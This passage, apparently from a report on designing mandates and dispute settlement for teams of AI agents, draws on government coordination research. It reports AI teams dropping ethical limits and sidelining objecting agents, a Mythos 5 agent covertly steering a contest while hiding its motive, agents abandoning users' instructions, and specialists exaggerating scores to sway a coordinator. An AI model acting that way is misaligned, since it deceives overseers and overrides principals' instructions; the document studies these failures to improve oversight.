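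Most issues belonged almost entirely to one party. On issues that the parties' election programmes did not mention, disagreement barely affected sharing, with a predicted sharing score of 0.23 for parties that agreed and 0.22 for parties far apart. On prominent issues, the predicted score rose from 0.27 for parties that agreed to 0.39 for parties far apart.

These results are less solid than the size of the dataset suggests. The measure can mislead when there are three or more parties. For example, it gives two Dutch parties a score of 0.83 on industrial policy, although one of them had no responsibility for it. Klüser's *Beyond Portfolios* (2020), an earlier analysis of much the same data, found that disagreement was associated with more sharing in Denmark and less in Germany, and made no clear difference in the Netherlands.

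*Colleagues or adversaries* (Klüser, Schmuck and Sieberer, 2024) provides more direct evidence that overlap leads to joint work. It examines about 3,000 German government bills from 1976 to 2013. The predicted chance that ministries from both governing parties would draft a bill together was 31% where responsibilities overlapped little (the 25th percentile) and 40% where they overlapped more (the 75th). That gap was about 5 points when a minister had little to gain by departing from the coalition's agreement, and almost three times as large when a minister had the most to gain. Overlap was not always enough. Five ministries shared responsibility for the subject of a 2013 law on measurement standards, but neither party cared much about it and the ministries did not draft it together.

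Overlap also slows work down. In Klüser's 2020 thesis, parties whose ministries paid more attention to an issue drafted more bills on it. A one-standard-deviation increase in attention went with more than twice as many bills when one party had the issue to itself, and 1.8 times as many when the parties shared it evenly. Klüser suggests that parties hold back bills they expect other ministries to delay or amend.

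This suggests giving each responsibility to one AI specialist by default, and sharing it only where a biased answer would do serious harm and the specialists are likely to disagree. In the release case, the company might ask both the sales and security agents whether a doubtful fault counts as serious, since security has a reason to say yes and sales a reason to say no. Two agents built on the same model may still miss the same problems, so this check is weaker than one between rival parties.

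### Boundaries obeyed too well

Clear boundaries can do harm even when nobody disputes them. The 9/11 Commission found an example in the search for two of the future hijackers. By March 2000, the CIA knew that one of them had flown to Los Angeles and that the other had an American visa, but it did not ask for them to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001. When the FBI then began looking for one of them, a criminal investigator wanted to help, but an FBI analyst told the investigator to stay out because of rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. The commission concluded that the staff had misunderstood the rules and that the investigator could have joined the search.

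According to Herrera and colleagues, the commission also criticised the division of intelligence among 14 competing agencies and recommended a central office to coordinate them, which Congress created in 2004. Herrera and colleagues doubt that putting rivals in the same organisation always helps, since competition can be fiercer within an organisation than between organisations. A coordinator would not necessarily have prevented the mistake in the FBI's search, but it might have been prevented by a rule that stated its exceptions and named someone who could quickly say whether it applied.

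Teams of AI agents can lose sight of a common aim in a similar way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, the agents wrote consulting proposals based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies, such as one over discriminatory lending. In the other two, they wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat and software to recommend news articles, where false articles tended to attract more views. The researchers scored the software by its results, such as missed cases and false articles. A language model graded the ethics of the proposals against the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

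With Claude Opus 4.1, teams writing proposals scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. In the two software tasks, teams scored 0.14 and 0.15 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting assignments, which raised their ethics scores, but 78% of the ethics gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

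The gap depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting and intensive-care tasks but was unchanged in the news task, and two GPT models showed no consistent gap. Teams therefore don't always behave worse, but a developer can't assume that a team will behave well because its model does.

Transcripts suggest that the ethical aim got lost partly because, once a manager had divided the task, agents tended to drop any constraint missing from their own instructions. Consultants with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without raising any. Colleagues often ignored the agents that objected and then left them off later emails. A limit on the whole task should therefore appear in the mandate of every specialist whose work could violate it.

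### Naming an owner for the whole result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make teams of AI agents behave more like single agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

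The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a project manager with eight coders. The manager assigned each coder one part of the program, and the coders could not message each other. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models.

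Reviewers did not close the gap, even when instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help, and neither did making coders report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two models in the sepsis task.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file. The manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and gave it to all the coders.

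| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

*Estimated gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across five models.*

In the sepsis task, teams with both measures were at least as safe as single agents. In the news task, the two measures together closed about two-thirds of the gap, and a lead alone made little difference.

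Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when somebody else could deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to do these things. After the researchers allowed for the three behaviours, the difference between single agents and teams shrank by 84% in the sepsis task but by only 16% in the news task. They observed the behaviours but did not control them, so the figures do not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The specification seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own part, but it did not make agents test more often.

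The results support giving one specialist both responsibility for the whole result and the power to change it. Reporting concerns to the manager was not enough, perhaps because the manager could read the code but not edit it.

However, all the agents in this study shared one task, and none had a mandate that conflicted with another's. The study is about how a team loses sight of a goal, and cannot show how a safety lead would fare against an equally determined cost lead.

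A team that acts like a single agent may not follow the principal's priorities. The instructions did not state which goal mattered more, so the single agent's preference for safety came from the model. A safety lead shifts the balance further towards safety and usually makes the program more expensive. In the study, the manager also wrote the specification, so a coordinator with the same job could insert its own priorities before any dispute began. The principal should supply, or at least approve, the targets in the specification.

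### Dividing a shared limit

Teams can also have shared limits that no agent is responsible for. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but ordinary teams ran 57 to 72 commands and broke the limit in all five runs.

| How the team handled the limit | Runs over the limit |
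| :- | :-: |
| Stated in the instructions only | 5 of 5 |
| Live count shown to the agents | 4 of 5 |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Showing the agents the count did reduce the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but that was still well over 20. Teams with quotas completed more of the task on average than teams whose commands were refused at the common limit (96% against 87%), although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the teams without quotas had to pass an extra check. Heng used one model and five runs per arrangement, which is enough to show that information alone can fail, but not how often.

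In an earlier round of the same study, Heng added software to enforce a limit, but it counted entries in an internal record instead of the commands it was meant to limit. The software made no difference, and some teams ran as many as 67 commands. A company that wants to limit the cost of a release should check that its software counts actual spending, not a figure that usually rises and falls with it.

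Quotas suit resources that divide easily, such as money, commands or hours on a test server, but they can waste capacity when one specialist runs out while another has some to spare. A release date cannot be divided, so a quota would not help sales and security agree on one.

### The three release mandates, rewritten

The company in the release case could write its mandates like this:

| Part of the mandate | Sales | Security | Cost |
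| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Goal | Win and keep customers for the new version | Protect customers and their data from attack | Keep the release affordable |
| Measure | First-year revenue, after refunds | Serious faults remaining at release, whoever finds the others | First-year spending, including repairs after release |
| Decides alone | Advertising | Which security tests to run | Which approved suppliers to use |
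| May veto | Nothing | Any version with a known fault on the company's list of serious kinds | Any purchase that would exceed the approved budget |
| Must consult | Security, before promising a date | Sales, before announcing a fault publicly | Security, before cutting any test |
| Test server | One day a week | Four days a week | None |
| Also owns | The accuracy of promises to customers | The safety of the assembled product, with power to reopen work on any part | Costs that nobody else has budgeted for |

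The server quota prevents two specialists from claiming the same day, and software can enforce it. The security agent has the widest powers, because it has to test the whole product and get faults fixed wherever they arise. But the company controls the list of which kinds of fault are serious, so the agent can't extend its veto by adding to it.

Before using the mandates, the company should check the vetoes against the options it expects. Security's veto rules out option A, shipping now, if the product has a fault on the list. If the approved budget doesn't cover the full audit in option C, cost's veto rules out C too, and only option B, the two-week delay, remains. The company would then have chosen the release date by setting a budget, perhaps without noticing. If the budget doesn't cover the repairs in option B either, the specialists can block every option. The company therefore needs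 a fallback, such as keeping the old version on sale until a human decides.

Only the company should be able to change the measures, vetoes and list of serious faults, so that the coordinator cannot delete an objection. If the budget covers both repairs and the audit, the two-week and eight-week delays both remain possible. Sales still prefers two weeks and security prefers eight, and neither can block the other's choice.

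## Letting the specialists settle a dispute themselves

A coordinator could choose between the two remaining release dates itself, or it could first ask the specialists to agree on one. If they settle it alone, the result will not reflect the coordinator's priorities, which is an advantage. But it may reflect something else the company never approved, such as the wishes of the most stubborn specialist or a formula that was easy to agree on.

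### Why governments settle disputes low down

Germany's federal ministries share a set of procedural rules, the *Gemeinsame Geschäftsordnung der Bundesministerien*. The rules give the first decision on any matter to the section responsible for it, usually a unit of at least five people. They are also meant to keep a task, the power to decide on it and the responsibility for it at the same working level.

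Working-level officials know the subject best, and the people above them have little capacity to spare. Sustainable Governance Indicators, a project that compares how well countries govern themselves, reports that Estonia's central government office can evaluate ministries' proposals only to a limited extent. In Finland, committees and working groups review a large majority of issues before the cabinet does. Passing a disagreement upward may also achieve nothing. In *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?* (Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert, 2016), a German official remarked that politicians would stop a document anyway if the working level could not agree on it.

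A coordinator's limited capacity is a weaker reason to let specialists settle a dispute themselves when the coordinator is an AI, because it can read a long dispute in seconds. The specialists' knowledge is still a reason, because they have seen the details and the coordinator usually works from summaries.

### Joint sign-off and consultation, step by step

When a matter affects several German ministries, one of them takes the lead and writes a draft. It must involve the other ministries fully and in good time. They receive the draft for joint sign-off (*Mitzeichnung*), have to deal with it quickly, and share their comments with the other ministries concerned. Within a ministry, a unit that signs accepts professional responsibility for the parts in its own field. The rules reserve sign-off for important matters, presumably because signatures would mean less if every matter required them.

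As long as the ministries disagree, the lead ministry may not take any generally binding decision that needs the others' consent. If officials cannot resolve the matter, the ministers have to try in person. The dispute goes to the cabinet only if that fails, in a paper that sets out the main points of disagreement and the proposed solutions. The dissenting ministry writes its own contribution, which the lead ministry must include, so the lead ministry can't be the only one to describe the objection.

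The European Commission (2024) has a similar procedure for its departments, but with firmer deadlines. The responsible department works with the others informally from the start. Once a draft is advanced enough, it formally consults every department with a legitimate interest, including the budget department if the draft could affect spending. They have at least ten working days to reply, and a department that does not reply counts as having agreed. The responsible department then revises the draft and, before the adoption procedure starts, must explain why it has ignored any comments. If departments still disagree, the Commission's Secretary-General may mediate or arbitrate under the President's authority.

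Treating silence as consent keeps a slow department from holding up everyone else. It is riskier with AI agents, which may be silent because they have crashed or have not yet read the message. In the shared purchases that Paliskara and colleagues studied, requests often reached the purchasing agent too late. A specialist whose field is at stake should therefore have to reply explicitly.

### Negative and positive coordination

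The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways for ministries to work on a common problem. In negative coordination, one unit writes a draft and the others check it only for harm to their own fields. In positive coordination, all the units work together from the start to find the best overall option. Most real cases fall between the two. As Radtke and colleagues explain, Scharpf expected positive coordination to produce broader and more innovative proposals, but also to take more time and cause more conflict.

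In the release case, the outcome under negative coordination depends heavily on who writes the draft. Sales would propose the two-week delay and security the eight-week delay. Neither can block the other's choice, so the same mandates and scores can lead to either date. Objections also only remove options, and nobody has the job of adding one.

With positive coordination, the specialists might notice that most of the remaining risk comes from one new feature. They could then propose an option D, to ship in two weeks with that feature switched off until the audit is finished. Suppose it scores 55 for sales, 80 for security and 45 for cost. Compared with the plain two-week delay, sales and cost each lose 5 points and security gains 25. If the company decides by a weighted average of the scores, D is better whenever security has more than a sixth of the total weight.

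Les Metcalfe, a scholar of public management, put such practices on a nine-step scale in the 1990s. On the lower steps, ministries (1) decide independently, (2) inform each other, (3) consult each other, (4) avoid contradicting one another in public and (5) seek agreement. On the higher steps, the centre (6) arbitrates, (7) sets limits on what ministries may do, (8) sets priorities and (9) pursues one strategy for the whole government. Negative coordination fits best around the fourth step, positive coordination at the fifth and a coordinator's ruling at the sixth. Metcalfe thought each step depends on the ones below it. If that also holds for agents, a coordinator will rule badly when its specialists don't inform and consult one another properly.

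Formal rules can encourage positive coordination but don't guarantee it. According to Sustainable Governance Indicators, consultation procedures in Finland and New Zealand are meant to help ministries find opportunities as well as incompatibilities. Estonia also requires ministries to consult each other, through an online system for draft laws, but critics call this consultation a passive minimum that rarely produces useful suggestions.

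### What three German working groups did

Governments often set up working groups across ministries, hoping for positive coordination. Radtke and colleagues examined three German groups, on raw materials, immigration and adapting to climate change, using documents and 24 interviews from 2014 and 2015. They looked at whether one ministry or several led each group, and whether members negotiated together or mainly protected their own fields.

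The environment ministry led the climate group, chaired its meetings and wrote its drafts. Members saw their main task as representing their own ministries, and one described developing a sense of "where things could go wrong". The group was supposed to produce a plan for the whole government, but its plan assigned each project to a single ministry and contained no joint activities.

The economics ministry led the raw materials group in much the same way. It wanted secure supplies for industry, whereas the environment ministry wanted more recycling. Other members did not challenge the content of the economics ministry's drafts, and ministries dealt with conflicts in pairs when they thought it necessary. High raw material prices put pressure on the ministries to act together, but as prices fell, each went back to insisting on its own goals.

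In the immigration group, the interior and foreign ministries shared the lead. The interior ministry usually dominated this field and tended to treat immigration as a security matter. The development ministry joined the two in a steering group, and five subgroups worked on different parts of the problem at the same time. Every member could contribute ideas. The group's brief was two pages long and rather vague, which one interviewee welcomed because it left room to develop a joint strategy before ministries had fixed their positions.

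Radtke and colleagues classed only the immigration group as positive coordination. That does not prove that sharing the lead caused the positive coordination, because their definition of it included a shared lead. The officials who set up this group were also more senior. Its subgroups had met only since spring 2015 and had mostly exchanged information. They had not yet drafted a strategy, the stage at which disagreements over content would be hardest to avoid.

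The other two groups are a clearer warning that members given a finished draft by one party have little reason to do more than defend their own fields. A simple precaution with AI specialists is to have each propose an option before seeing the others'.

### How bilateral settlements fail

The climate plan is an example of a lowest common denominator. Each ministry could accept it because it required none of them to change anything jointly with another. Sales and security could reach a similar settlement by agreeing to release "as soon as adequate testing allows", but the company would still have no release date.

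A more persistent problem arises when everyone has to agree. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) compared German federalism with the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In both, member governments took part directly in central decisions, which needed unanimous or nearly unanimous consent. The effect of such a rule depends on what happens if the governments don't agree. Before a common policy exists, each government carries on alone, so it will join only if it expects to benefit. Once the policy exists, it stays in force by default, so a single government that prefers it can block any change, even after circumstances have made the policy a bad one.

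The release case shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose the old version stays on sale until the specialists agree, and that this fallback and the other options score as follows.

| Option | Sales | Security | Cost |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| Keep the old version on sale | 5 | 70 | 30 |
| B: ship in two weeks with the main faults fixed | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| D: as B, with the riskiest feature off until the audit ends | 55 | 80 | 45 |
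| C: ship in eight weeks after a full audit | 15 | 100 | 40 |

Each specialist accepts only an option that it scores above the fallback. If the fallback is to keep the old version, security rejects B, but all three specialists would accept C or D. If the fallback is B instead, sales and cost reject C. They also reject D, which each of them scores five points below B. Changing only the fallback therefore leaves the specialists with B, although the company may well have preferred D.

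Scharpf called this style of negotiation "bargaining". Each party agrees only if it does at least as well as it would without a deal. In what he called "problem solving", the parties look for the best way to reach a common goal and treat who gains and who loses as a separate question. Problem solving produces better policy, but it requires trust and a genuinely shared goal. Scharpf expected groups to return to bargaining when they lost either one.

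Bargaining agents can still reach a good outcome if the winners compensate the losers. The security agent could offer the sales agent one of its four days a week on the test server in return for accepting D. It might also offer to skip an expensive test to win over the cost agent. The second offer is more troubling because the customers whose data the test protects would bear the risk without taking part in the bargaining. The security agent's mandate lets it choose its tests, but surely not trade them away for another agent's support.

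European farm policy was a much larger trade of this kind. Germany accepted the policy in exchange for a common market for industrial goods, which helped its exporters, and also insisted on high farm prices to protect its farmers. Scharpf points out that consumers and taxpayers paid twice, through food prices far above the world level and through subsidies for buying, storing and disposing of the surplus. The agriculture ministers who negotiated had little reason to limit these costs, since none of them fell on their own budgets.

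Compensation is not always possible. The losers may be giving up something that has no price, such as their autonomy, or nobody may know how large the loss will be. A policy can then survive even if a better one would leave more for everyone to share. By 1984, even limited changes required both a British threat to leave and the looming bankruptcy of the farm policy. This is a trap because the members also have to agree on any change to the decision rule itself. *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?* (Scharpf, 2005) describes how a high-powered German commission set up in 2003 failed to agree on constitutional reforms.

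Unlike those governments, a company can have its coordinator rule when the specialists do not agree. It falls into the trap only if the coordinator waits indefinitely for unanimity or keeps an old settlement until every specialist consents to change it. For instance, if the specialists had agreed on two weeks of repairs for every version and attacks later became much more frequent, sales could still block a change by insisting on two weeks.

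### Signs of trouble in a message log

Agents leave a written record, so a company can look for these failures more easily than a government can. The signs below follow from how each failure works, but they have not been tested.

| Failure | What the messages may contain | What to check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lowest common denominator | Each draft drops whatever somebody objected to, and the final text defers the hard part or uses words such as "adequate" | Does the settlement answer the question that started the dispute? |
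| Trade at an absent party's expense | One specialist gives way on the date in return for a concession on an unrelated subject | Whose results get worse, and did anyone responsible for them take part? |
| Joint-decision trap | The same specialist rejects one proposal after another by comparing each with the current arrangement | Would the company choose the current arrangement today? |

These signs are reasons to read a settlement closely, but none of them proves that it is bad. Vague wording can be sensible when a fact won't be known until next week, and many trades benefit everyone they affect.

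### What AI agents do when they have to agree

AI agents can agree easily when they share a goal. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* produced its 8,511 conflicts by placing two to six simulated robots on a grid and requiring each to reach a different location. When several wanted the same location, each robot asked its own copy of the same language model who should get it, and the copies could not exchange messages about the conflict. If their answers differed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the software chose at random.

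Five of the seven models, all small ones, gave matching answers at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and the best did so in 99%. The other two did so in only 70.7% and 60.6%. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* gives an example of how agreement was possible. Robot 1 is three steps from location G and five from H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. If robot 1 takes G because it is nearer, robot 2 needs eight steps to reach H. If robot 2 takes G instead, both finish within five steps, and both copies of the model chose this option.

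These robots had one common aim, the same table of distances and a shared way to measure which answer was better. They knew that the others were identical models. The sales and security agents have none of this unless the company gives it to them. The result supports letting agents settle disputes over shared resources, such as who uses the test server first, at least after the particular model has been tested. It provides very little evidence about goal conflicts. A random draw is a reasonable last resort for assigning places in a queue, but not for choosing between sales and security.

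Agents that do discuss a problem may agree too readily. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents tasks from research on human groups. In one, the team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent received NASA's correct ranking and the reasons for it. After four rounds of discussion, the majority view became the team's answer.

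The teams' rankings had 82% more error than the expert's own when the other agents knew who the expert was, and 79% more when they did not, so telling them made no clear difference. In one conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew was on the sunlit side and had temperature control in their spacesuits. Another agent acknowledged these points but suggested moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues call this integrative compromise, which means treating an expert's view as one opinion to average with the rest. In two of the three tasks, teams that did this more had significantly larger errors, and larger teams generally did worse. Compromising also meant that a single agent trying to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

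In their most quoted result, teams on five sets of exam-style questions scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they would have scored by picking the best agent for each question in hindsight. That is a stricter test than comparison with the best single model. Teams that did not know which agent was the expert did only slightly worse than that model on four of the sets and clearly worse on the fifth. Teams that did know beat it on four sets, including a collection of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 36% against 29%. The figures come from 100 questions per set, so the smaller differences may be chance.

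The Moon task also used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both old, small models. Newer models may be better at using what one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and spread the decisive facts among the agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

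For a coordinator, it matters whether the specialists have compromised on a goal or on a fact. A date between the ones that sales and security want may be a good answer, because neither agent is an expert on what the company values most. But if security has good evidence that an attack is likely and sales is guessing that it isn't, an estimate halfway between theirs is worse than security's. The specialists should settle factual questions on the evidence rather than bargain over them.

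### The contest that favoured its proposer

In Anthropic's backend experiment, some Mythos 5 agents ended their fight with a performance contest between their languages. The contest resembles problem solving because anyone could check the result.

However, the agent that wanted the language Rust expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", considered which measures would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the contest, lost, and handed over the code. Anthropic notes that they gave up their own users' instructions by doing so.

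Nobody had told the agents to choose the fastest version. A user may have wanted another language because the company's staff could maintain it, which a speed test wouldn't measure. The losing agents also had no authority to abandon their instructions. They could have reported that the three instructions conflicted and asked what to do, as agents did in many of the other truces.

The release agents could make the same mistake if sales suggested choosing the date with the highest forecast revenue. Sales might forecast honestly and calculate correctly, but using revenue as the criterion would already have largely decided the date. Someone reading a log of the messages would see only a reasonable offer and two acceptances, because the Rust agent's motive appeared in its reasoning and not in its messages. It is safer for a company to forbid specialists to settle a goal conflict by any criterion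 it has not approved than to rely on spotting such motives.

### A protocol for settling disputes

The company could let its specialists settle disputes under rules like these:

1. Every specialist whose measure of success could change must take part and reply explicitly. For the release date, that means all three. Each proposes at least one option before seeing the others' proposals, and the coordinator may add participants but not remove them.
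2. Specialists may trade resources that their mandates give them, such as server days or unspent money. They may not trade facts, vetoes, safety tests, company limits or an instruction from the principal. They also may not invent a criterion for choosing between goals.
3. They have two rounds of proposals and a fixed deadline, so that an agent that has stopped working cannot delay the others.
4. The coordinator rules if time runs out, a required specialist does not reply, or the settlement breaks the second rule. It also rules if the settlement leaves the original question open, harms someone whom no participant represents, or renews an old arrangement only because one specialist refuses to change it.

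The two-round limit is a judgement, and a company should adjust it after looking at real disputes. The number of rounds matters less than what happens at the deadline. If the old version stayed on sale whenever talks failed, the security specialist could get its way by refusing every early date. A ruling based on the company's priorities gives specialists less reason to hold out.

The coordinator should reject a settlement only on the listed grounds. If it could reject any date it disliked, the specialists would have to find one that suited it, and its priorities would still shape the result. The coordinator should also keep proposals from failed talks. If sales refuses option D over five points, the specialists have no agreement, but the coordinator can now choose D, which did not exist when the dispute began.

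## Hearing each side and checking what it reports

When talks over the release date fail, the coordinator has to rule using reports from specialists that each favour a particular answer. There is a good argument for keeping partisan specialists rather than giving the whole investigation to one neutral agent, because each specialist has a reason to search hard for evidence on its own side. But each also has a reason to exaggerate, so the coordinator needs ways to check their reports.

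### Organised disagreement among a president's advisers

The political scientist Alexander George looked for failures in how American presidents decided whether to intervene or escalate abroad. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) proposes that a president organise disagreement among advisers instead of suppressing it. The president would have to make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and catch failures in the process before they affect the decision.

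Richard Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons illustrates the first task. According to a note in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, only the Army really wanted the weapons, but the question had not reached the president, because neither the defence secretary nor the secretary of state would risk the political damage of recommending a change. A formal White House request for a study helped bring it to him. The release case has a similar gap, because none of the three specialists ranks option D (a two-week delay with the riskiest feature switched off) first. The coordinator may therefore have to ask one of them to argue for it.

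Pfiffner (2005) explains in *Presidential Decision Making* that George wanted advocates to have similar intellectual and bureaucratic resources. For AI specialists, this would mean equally capable models with equal token budgets and access to data. If the sales agent runs on a stronger model than the security agent, it may argue more persuasively even when its case is no better.

One failure George had in mind is the "straw man" option, which officials add to a list only to make their favourite look good. Another is the tame devil's advocate, whom colleagues hear out politely and then ignore, as happened in the debates over Vietnam. Real dissenters could be excluded. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly argued against bombing North Vietnam in February 1965 and was then shut out of the inner circle for some months. A specialist with its own mandate should be a better source of objections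 than a general-purpose agent told to play devil's advocate, provided that nobody can remove the specialist from the discussion.

Evidence that the method improves decisions is encouraging but limited. Pfiffner contrasts Dwight Eisenhower, who heard advisers debate before deciding in 1954 not to send ground troops to Vietnam, with Lyndon Johnson, who discouraged debate before escalating the war in 1965. But George observed that none of the participants in the 1954 crisis had an adequate analysis of the situation, even though advocacy was unusually vigorous. Debate can't make up for information that none of the advocates has found. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), concluded that practices of this kind had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for a firm evaluation.

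Advocates are also of little use if they agree. In a 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens examined four foreign policy issues from Jimmy Carter's first two years as president, when the process came close to George's model. The process did not produce several options when the advisers held similar views. Specialists built on one model could easily hold similar views too. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Specialists with different mandates should vary more than that.

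Destler (1972) objected in *Comment*, a reply to George, that George had carefully defined the job of the official who would run the process but had paid little attention to how that official would get the leverage to do it. Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, an aide to John F. Kennedy, who said that presidents hesitate to overrule a cabinet member because choosing between pieces of advice also means choosing between advisers, and the loser's standing suffers. Both problems are smaller with AI agents, because software can give a coordinator the power to demand evidence from every specialist, and a specialist that loses a ruling has no standing to protect in the next dispute.

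### Why two advocates can find more than one investigator

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made a different case for partisans in *Advocates* (1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sums it up with the example of an industry minister, whose job is to speak for industry and not for the environment. The argument is that a decision is often easier to verify than the quality of the evidence behind it, so organisations tend to reward people according to what was decided. Such rewards work badly for a single investigator who should look at both sides.

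Suppose a decision can favour A, favour B or leave things as they are. Searching for evidence on one side costs an agent K and succeeds with probability x. If evidence turns up for one side only, the decision goes that way. If it turns up for both sides or neither, nothing changes. An agent that earns w whenever the decision favours A or B, and nothing otherwise, can expect

- xw − K from searching on one side, and
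- 2x(1 − x)w − 2K from searching on both.

With x at 0.6, w at 100 and K at 10, one search is worth 50 to the agent and two are worth 28. The second search costs another 10 and lowers the chance of a reward from 60% to 48%, since evidence for B may cancel out evidence for A. A second search is worthwhile only if xw(1 − 2x) is at least K, so no reward is large enough when x is one half or more.

Two agents can solve the problem if each searches on one side and earns a reward only when the decision favours that side. If both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), or 24% in this example. A reward of K/[x(1 − x)], about 42, then just covers each agent's cost of searching on average. The decision maker gets both searches for an expected payment of 20, equal to their total cost.

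For AI, this matters most when a developer trains or selects agents by whether the coordinator adopts their recommendations. A neutral agent that reports "the considerations balance" might have found strong evidence on both sides or hardly looked, and the coordinator would make the same decision either way. The advantage of two advocates disappears if the developer can check evidence directly and reward each finding, because a single agent then has as much reason as two advocates to look for evidence on both sides.

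Beniers and colleagues give another reason to hear advocates one at a time. In many European budget rounds, spending ministries first argue for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. If both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the middle. It will stop searching unless it is rewarded for a middle result, but that reward may also go to an advocate that did no work. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, its reward can depend on what the first one found. Searching in turn takes longer or leaves less time for each search, but this is a smaller drawback for software than for ministries.

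*Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) found, in a related model, that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. However, the model by Beniers and colleagues assumes that agents cannot forge or conceal evidence. In the release case, each specialist reports its scores, and nothing prevents it from forging or concealing them.

### How exaggeration changes the release date

Suppose the coordinator allows no vetoes, multiplies the three specialists' scores for each option, and chooses the highest product. Among the original three options, it selects the two-week delay if everyone is truthful. Security can change the result by reporting 0 instead of 10 for A and 15 instead of 55 for B.

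| Option | Product of truthful scores | Product after security exaggerates |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| A: ship now | 100 × 10 × 60 = 60,000 | 100 × 0 × 60 = 0 |
| B: ship in two weeks | 60 × 55 × 50 = 165,000 | 60 × 15 × 50 = 45,000 |
| C: ship in eight weeks | 15 × 100 × 40 = 60,000 | 15 × 100 × 40 = 60,000 |

Option C, which security wanted, now wins by 60,000 to 45,000. Any score below 10 for A and below 20 for B would have been enough for C to win. Sales could respond by giving C a score of 0. If security then gave B a 0 too, all three products would be zero and the coordinator could no longer use the scores to choose.

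If a developer keeps the versions of a specialist whose recommendations win most often, the developer may end up with one that gives extreme scores, even if no agent planned it. The coordinator can't fix this by discounting every report, because that penalises specialists that report truthfully.

### What a better formula can and cannot do

Replacing the product with another formula would not entirely remove the incentive to misreport. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that turn participants' reports into a single choice. If at least three options can win, participants may have any ranking of them, and the rule leaves nothing to chance, then either one participant always gets its favourite among those options or some participant can sometimes do better by misreporting. Gibbard's version covers scores as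 well as rankings.

The theorem does not mean that lying helps in every dispute, or that a specialist will know when it does. In the example above, the security agent needed a rough idea of the other agents' scores. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two options, where a majority vote gives no agent a reason to misreport.

It also allows rules that are safe from lying when preferences follow a known pattern. If each specialist likes a date less the further it is from its favourite, as all three do in the release case, the coordinator can choose the middle one of their three favourite dates, and no specialist can gain by lying. But two of the specialists favour shipping now and the third favours shipping in eight weeks, so this rule would make the poor choice of shipping now, which security scores at 10.

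A minister's preferences are private, whereas the company wrote the AI specialist's goal and chose how to measure it. The company can therefore fix in advance how many points a given result is worth, and ask specialists to forecast results instead of scoring options. Specialists can still misreport their forecasts, but others can check them.

### Splitting the difference or choosing one offer

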